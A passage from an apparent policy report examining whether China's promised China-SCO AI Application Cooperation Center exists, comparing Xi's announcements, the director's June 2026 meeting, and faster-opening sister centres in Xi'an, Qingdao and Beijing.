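These plans could complement a Chinese centre. Chinese developers can offer models and products, while a centre in Dushanbe or Kazakhstan would be better placed to collect Tajik or Kazakh text, train local staff and find out what ministries need. Neither government seems to regard China as a rival in AI. Both signed the WAICO agreement, and at the Shanghai conference Kazakhstan's president praised China's "remarkable achievements" in AI (President of Kazakhstan, *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026).

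Competition is more likely over where the data is held and who makes the decisions. In Bishkek, Mirziyoyev proposed an open multilingual data corpus for the SCO, which would serve much the same purpose as the shared corpora in China's Construction Plan. If the SCO ran the corpus, members would decide its rules by consensus. If the Chinese centre ran it, China would presumably have more control over what went in and who could use it. Kazakhstan proposed a regional network of AI centres at the same summit, and Pakistan, which now chairs the SCO, proposed a framework for "sovereign AI infrastructure", as CADE reports. Countries with few AI engineers can't staff all of these, so some of the plans will probably merge or fail.

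### Two readings of "sovereignty"

Nearly every text discussed here appeals to sovereignty. On a sympathetic reading, countries that have had little part in making the rules for AI want a say in them, and want foreign suppliers to obey their laws. The 2023 initiative puts that duty on suppliers, which include Chinese companies. *全球南方视角下的大金砖人工智能合作* (Jiang et al., 2026), a Fudan University report on AI cooperation among the BRICS countries, describes a need to escape developed countries' "monopoly" on rules. Lingua Sinica, which is critical of China's approach, notes that no major Western economy joined WAICO, so rich Western countries will at least not outvote developing ones there.

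Lingua Sinica argues that in Communist Party usage, "respecting national sovereignty" usually means rules centred on the state, at the expense of citizens and others with a stake in the technology. The SCO texts partly support this. The 2022 programme puts the protection of human rights first among its principles, although it also lists law enforcement among the purposes of AI. The 2025 statement mentions neither human rights nor privacy. In Bishkek, members rejected the misuse of AI to harm people's lives and health or a state's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity, but did not mention surveillance or censorship by governments.

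Support for sovereignty extends beyond China and its closest partners. In July 2026 an Indian minister told the SCO that the international order should rest on sovereignty, territorial integrity and international law, according to IANS's *India bats for 'meaningful cooperation' between SCO members to address global challenges* (2026). India's absence from the AI statement is therefore poor evidence that it objects to the word "sovereignty".

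Both readings can be true of the same government. Kyrgyzstan, for example, has good reason to want a Kyrgyz-language model under its own control. That control would also let its officials shape the model's answers about the government, and the AI statement includes no way for citizens to object.

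## Has the centre been built?

As of early December 2026, the centre had a director, but there was no public evidence that it had opened. No known report in Chinese, Russian or English gives its address, host institution, budget or charter. None describes an opening ceremony, names a government that has signed up as a partner, or mentions a training course, dataset or model from the centre. Most likely, China has set up or started to set up an organisation under the centre's name, but the joint centre it invited other countries to build does not exist yet.

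### The director

The only evidence that the centre is more than a promise comes from a meeting in Beijing on 2 June 2026 between its director, Pan Jingyu, and the SCO's secretary-general, Nurlan Yermekbayev. According to the SCO's account, Pan said the new centre "was created" on Xi's initiative. Pan also described its goals, priorities and "scientific and technical capabilities" and made some suggestions, but the account gives no details of any of these.

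The SCO is a better source than a Chinese newspaper would be, since its secretary-general, Yermekbayev, met the centre's director. Still, Pan was the one who said the centre had been created. Yermekbayev offered to establish ties with the centre, which suggests that it and the SCO had not yet worked together. The centre may also have had little in place beyond a director.

An earlier meeting may be a clue to who hosts the centre. On 31 October 2025 an SCO deputy secretary-general, Sohail Khan, met leaders of the NDRC and representatives of Zhongguancun, Beijing's main technology district. According to the SCO, they discussed how the district could work with SCO members on education, science and technology, including AI. The NDRC had hosted the forum where China published the Construction Plan, so the centre could well have ended up in Zhongguancun rather than Tianjin, though the account of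 the meeting does not mention the centre.

### What China promised, and when

| Date | Speaker and place | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2025 | China, at the Tianjin AI forum | Invites SCO members "to work together to build" the centre |
| 1 September 2025 | Xi, at the Tianjin summit | China is "ready to build" it "with all sides" |
| 2 June 2026 | Pan, at the SCO Secretariat | The centre "was created" |
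| 17 July 2026 | Xi, at the Shanghai AI conference | China will "establish" centres with six groupings, including the SCO |
| 1 September 2026 | Xi, at the Bishkek summit | "We will develop" the centre |

When Xi first offered an AI centre, he said only that China was "ready to build" it together with others. He was firmer about other projects in the same speech. Xinhua's *Xi addresses 'SCO Plus' Meeting in China's Tianjin* (2025) reports that he said China "will establish" three platforms for cooperation with the SCO, on energy, green industry and the digital economy, and "will set up" three centres, for scientific and technological innovation, higher education, and vocational and technical education.

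The July 2026 pledge was firmer but less specific to the SCO. Xi made it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which he was attending in person for the first time, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW. In the SCO's English summary, China will establish the centres "with partners from" the six groupings. But in the Chinese wording reported by China News Service, China will build them *for* the groupings, which leaves more of the work and control with China.

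Both versions put the pledge and the 5,000 training places under the phrase "in the next five years". If the phrase applies to the centres too, China has until the middle of 2031 to build them. No known earlier announcement set an opening date, so China has not missed a deadline.

The English versions from Bishkek differ again. The official text of Xi's speech reads, "We will develop an international AI application cooperation center with fellow SCO countries". Xinhua's *Xi puts forward four-point proposal at SCO Bishkek summit* (2026) reports that China "will also establish" a centre "for SCO countries". CADE, writing from outside China, reported that China had "announced plans" for one, as though the idea were new.

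### What the future tense shows

Fifteen months after the Construction Plan, Chinese President Xi Jinping was still talking about the centre in the future tense. This suggests that it was not finished, since he would probably have mentioned an opening if there had been one. But his wording is weak evidence that nothing existed.

The Chinese verb in the July pledge, *jianshe*, can mean building something new or developing something already started. In the official English text of the Bishkek speech, Xi promises to "establish" a port economy centre in Tianjin and a basic education centre, but to "develop" the AI centre. Both English verbs are probably translations of *jianshe*. The translator may have known that the AI centre was already under way, or may just have wanted to vary the wording.

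The BRICS case is stronger evidence that a Chinese promise to build a centre for a group does not mean the group has none. China promised in July 2026 to build an AI centre for BRICS, but a China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center had already been launching products a year earlier. China may intend to enlarge or rename that centre, or to build a second one.

Xi also used the future tense when he promised the basic education centre, which opened nine days later. More than three months after Bishkek, there is still no report that the AI centre has opened.

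### One project or two?

The centre's name has changed. The Construction Plan called it the China-SCO Member States AI Application Cooperation Center. The SCO's account of Pan's visit calls it the "Center for Cooperation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence", without the word "application", and since July 2026 Chinese leaders have called it an "international" AI application cooperation centre.

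These are probably all the same project. The partners and purpose are the same, and no source mentions two China-SCO AI centres. Pan traced the centre to Xi's speech of September 2025, in which Xi offered "the" AI application cooperation centre, apparently the one in the plan published three months earlier. The word "international" appeared when China promised centres to six groupings at once, so it looks like a shared label for all six. The "an" in the English wording of the Bishkek offer, "an" international centre, is not evidence that Xi meant a new one, because Chinese has no articles.

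No document states the connection, however. China may have dropped parts of the 2025 plan, such as the shared datasets or the "sovereign" models, while keeping the name.

### China's other centres for the SCO

China has opened other centres for the SCO much faster.

| Centre | Xi's announcement | Opening | Lead body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher education, Xi'an | 1 September 2025 | 2 September 2025 | Xi'an Jiaotong University and Shaanxi province |
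| Science and technology innovation, Qingdao | 1 September 2025 | 4 September 2025 | Not stated |
| Basic education, Beijing | 1 September 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Beijing city government |
| AI applications | 1 September 2025 | None reported | Not known |

The gaps were only a few days, so China must have prepared these centres before Xi announced them. Xi'an Jiaotong University's president called it the leading university "in preparing for the center", according to the university's *China-SCO Higher Education Cooperation Center launched in Xi'an* (2025). Two national ministries backed the project. At the unveiling, the university released the centre's construction plan and projects that included a summer school, overseas internships and a common curriculum. The AI centre's plan had come out three months earlier, so by that measure it was ahead of the Xi'an centre.

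The digital economy platform, another September 2025 promise, also opened on 2 September, according to Xinhua's *Взаимодействие стран ШОС в сфере цифровизации* (2026), a Russian-language review of digital cooperation in the SCO.

Opening a centre of this kind requires little, though. Officials unveiled the basic education centre at a trade fair in Beijing. It has an office in the city's Chaoyang District and a list of tasks, including teacher training and the use of AI in schools. The centre was to invite education departments from SCO members to help build it only after the unveiling, according to The Beijing News' *中国—上海合作组织基础教育合作中心揭牌* (2026). Xinhua's *China, SCO members deepen basic education cooperation, with AI in focus* (2026) also describes the invitations as still to come. China evidently does not need foreign partners to open a "China-SCO" centre, and could have opened the AI centre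 in the same way.

### What such centres do once they open

The Qingdao centre began with ten international projects in fields such as biomedicine, equipment manufacturing and farming. China Daily's *China-SCO Sci-Tech Innovation Cooperation Center unveiled in Qingdao* (2025) lists plans for it, including joint laboratories, a platform for transferring technology across borders and an alliance of think tanks. The Qingdao centre is also meant to help choose joint AI projects, which overlaps with the AI centre's role.

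Nine months later, on 29 June 2026, the Qingdao centre held a forum for officials, universities and companies from SCO countries. The SCO (2026) described it as a potential platform for finding partners and starting research, but did not report any results from the ten projects. The projects may still be going well, since public accounts of these centres tend to cover ceremonies and conferences much more often than the work between them.

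The China-BRICS centre is the closest comparison, because it deals with AI. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025 it launched a committee of companies, a guide for AI firms expanding abroad and an AI agent called Navigator that advises on foreign markets. The database behind this work covered AI policy, trade-zone rules and taxes in more than 30 countries and regions, according to China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025). Officials from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, presented these products.

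All of this is useful to a company that wants to sell AI in Brazil or South Africa, but it would do little to help a ministry build a model in its own language. In principle a Brazilian firm could use Navigator as easily as a Chinese one, but China has far more AI companies looking for foreign customers than most BRICS members do. If the SCO centre follows the same pattern, its "green channel" between sellers and buyers will probably come before the shared data and models, which may not follow at all.

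The China-SCO Big Data Cooperation Center is less well known but has a longer record. It dates from May 2023 and is based in Karamay, in China's Xinjiang region. In June 2026 it released a new edition of its "digital toolkit", a collection of infrastructure, technical solutions and applications for SCO members to copy. China Daily's *SCO helps boost digital progress* (2026) reports that the center's training programme, the "Tree of SCO", had drawn 1,000 attendees since 2023. CGTN reported that the Karamay forum launched a new programme for 1,000 people, but it may have mistaken the number already trained for a plan to train more.

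Symbat Ramazanov, a Kazakh entrepreneur and adviser to a regional government, told China Daily that he had visited Karamay ten times in three years, sometimes bringing delegations to the training. So a Chinese centre for the SCO can attract repeat visitors. The AI centre has no comparable record, and some of the training it was meant to provide is already available in Karamay.

### Why might the AI centre be slower?

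No official has explained the delay, or acknowledged that there is one, so what follows is inference.

The simplest explanation is that nobody was ready to host the AI centre. A university and a provincial government backed the Xi'an centre before the announcement, and Beijing's city government leads the one for basic education. For the AI centre, a planning agency and the city of Tianjin hosted a forum, but a centre needs an institution with staff and a building. Xi's phrase "ready to build" is consistent with the AI centre being at an earlier stage than the others.

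The work is also harder. A university can offer a summer school with its existing teachers, whereas several members limit sending data abroad, which makes it difficult to share datasets. But this difficulty would better explain why a centre did little after opening, and it does not explain the lack of a ceremony.

China may also have redesigned the project. By July 2026 it was promising similar centres to six groupings and had just founded WAICO, whose tasks overlap with theirs. Officials planning these bodies would have had good reason to delay the SCO centre until they had settled on a common model. However, there is no sign of a six-centre plan before July 2026, over a year after the Construction Plan.

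Other members' plans could also complicate the project. On 20 October 2026, seven weeks after Bishkek, Kazakhstan's prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, again proposed a network of AI centres under the SCO, this time to the members' heads of government in Dushanbe. The network would pool the members' technology and expertise, according to *Казахстан предложил создать сеть центров ИИ в рамках ШОС* (2026), a report from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Kazakhstan may see the Chinese centre as one part of such a network, but the proposal suggests that its government does not expect China's centre to meet the whole need. Such disagreement could slow a joint centre, though it would not stop China from opening its own part.

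Finally, the centre may be operating quietly. Pan's title and use of tense are consistent with a small office that has been operating since the first half of 2026. But Chinese institutions seldom open without publicity, especially when the president has promised them in two summit speeches.

### Events that are easy to mistake for the centre's work

Six weeks after the AI forum, China's National Data Administration and Tianjin's city government held the 2025 SCO Digital Economy Forum in Tianjin. It opened on 11 July with over 1,500 guests. In *SCO's digital economy forum boosts integration*, Fan and Yan report calls for better-connected infrastructure and shared innovation. They also report that the founder of 360 Security Group, a Chinese internet company, offered to protect the digital infrastructure of SCO countries, a commercial offer with obvious security implications for the buyer.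 Nothing in their report concerns the AI centre.

The Karamay event of 11 June 2026 has a similar name but belongs to a different series. It was the fourth China-SCO Digital Technology Cooperation Development Forum. According to the SCO (2026), its organisers were China's industry ministry and the state research institute that also works with the BRICS centre. China Daily reported that T.R. Midhun, an SCO deputy secretary-general, told the forum that digital cooperation had reached a stage that demanded "substantial breakthroughs" and urged members to turn ideas into tangible results.

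The China-Central Asia Cooperation Forum held a session on AI in Nanjing on 2 December 2026. Its closing document, the Nanjing Initiative, mentions promoting digital and AI cooperation, according to Xinhua's *人工智能打开中国中亚合作新空间* (2026). Participants also unveiled projects in cross-border medical care and automated inspection. Xinhua's *AI opens new frontier for China-Central Asia cooperation* (2026) reports that Khan, the SCO official who had met the NDRC and Zhongguancun a year earlier, tried out a wearable AI translator. Neither report mentions the AI centre, even though four of the five Central Asian countries at the forum are SCO members. This is only weak evidence that the centre is not yet operating, because the forum is not an SCO event, but a working centre would have had an obvious interest in the session.

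There is no known report of a second China-SCO AI Cooperation Forum in 2026. Two speeches by Stephen Jackson, the UN's resident coordinator in China, could suggest otherwise. He gave the first at the AI theme day of WIE 2026, a technology expo in Tianjin. He gave the other in Zhongguancun on 2 July 2026, at an event that the UN's transcript does not name. In that speech, *Opening Remarks and Strategic Perspectives on International AI Cooperation for Sustainable Development* (Jackson, 2026), he praised the SCO's "vision and drive" and asked his audience to imagine its members sharing AI early-warning systems and crop forecasting. He presented these as "actionable ideas", not existing projects, and did not mention the centre that Pan had described to the SCO a month earlier.
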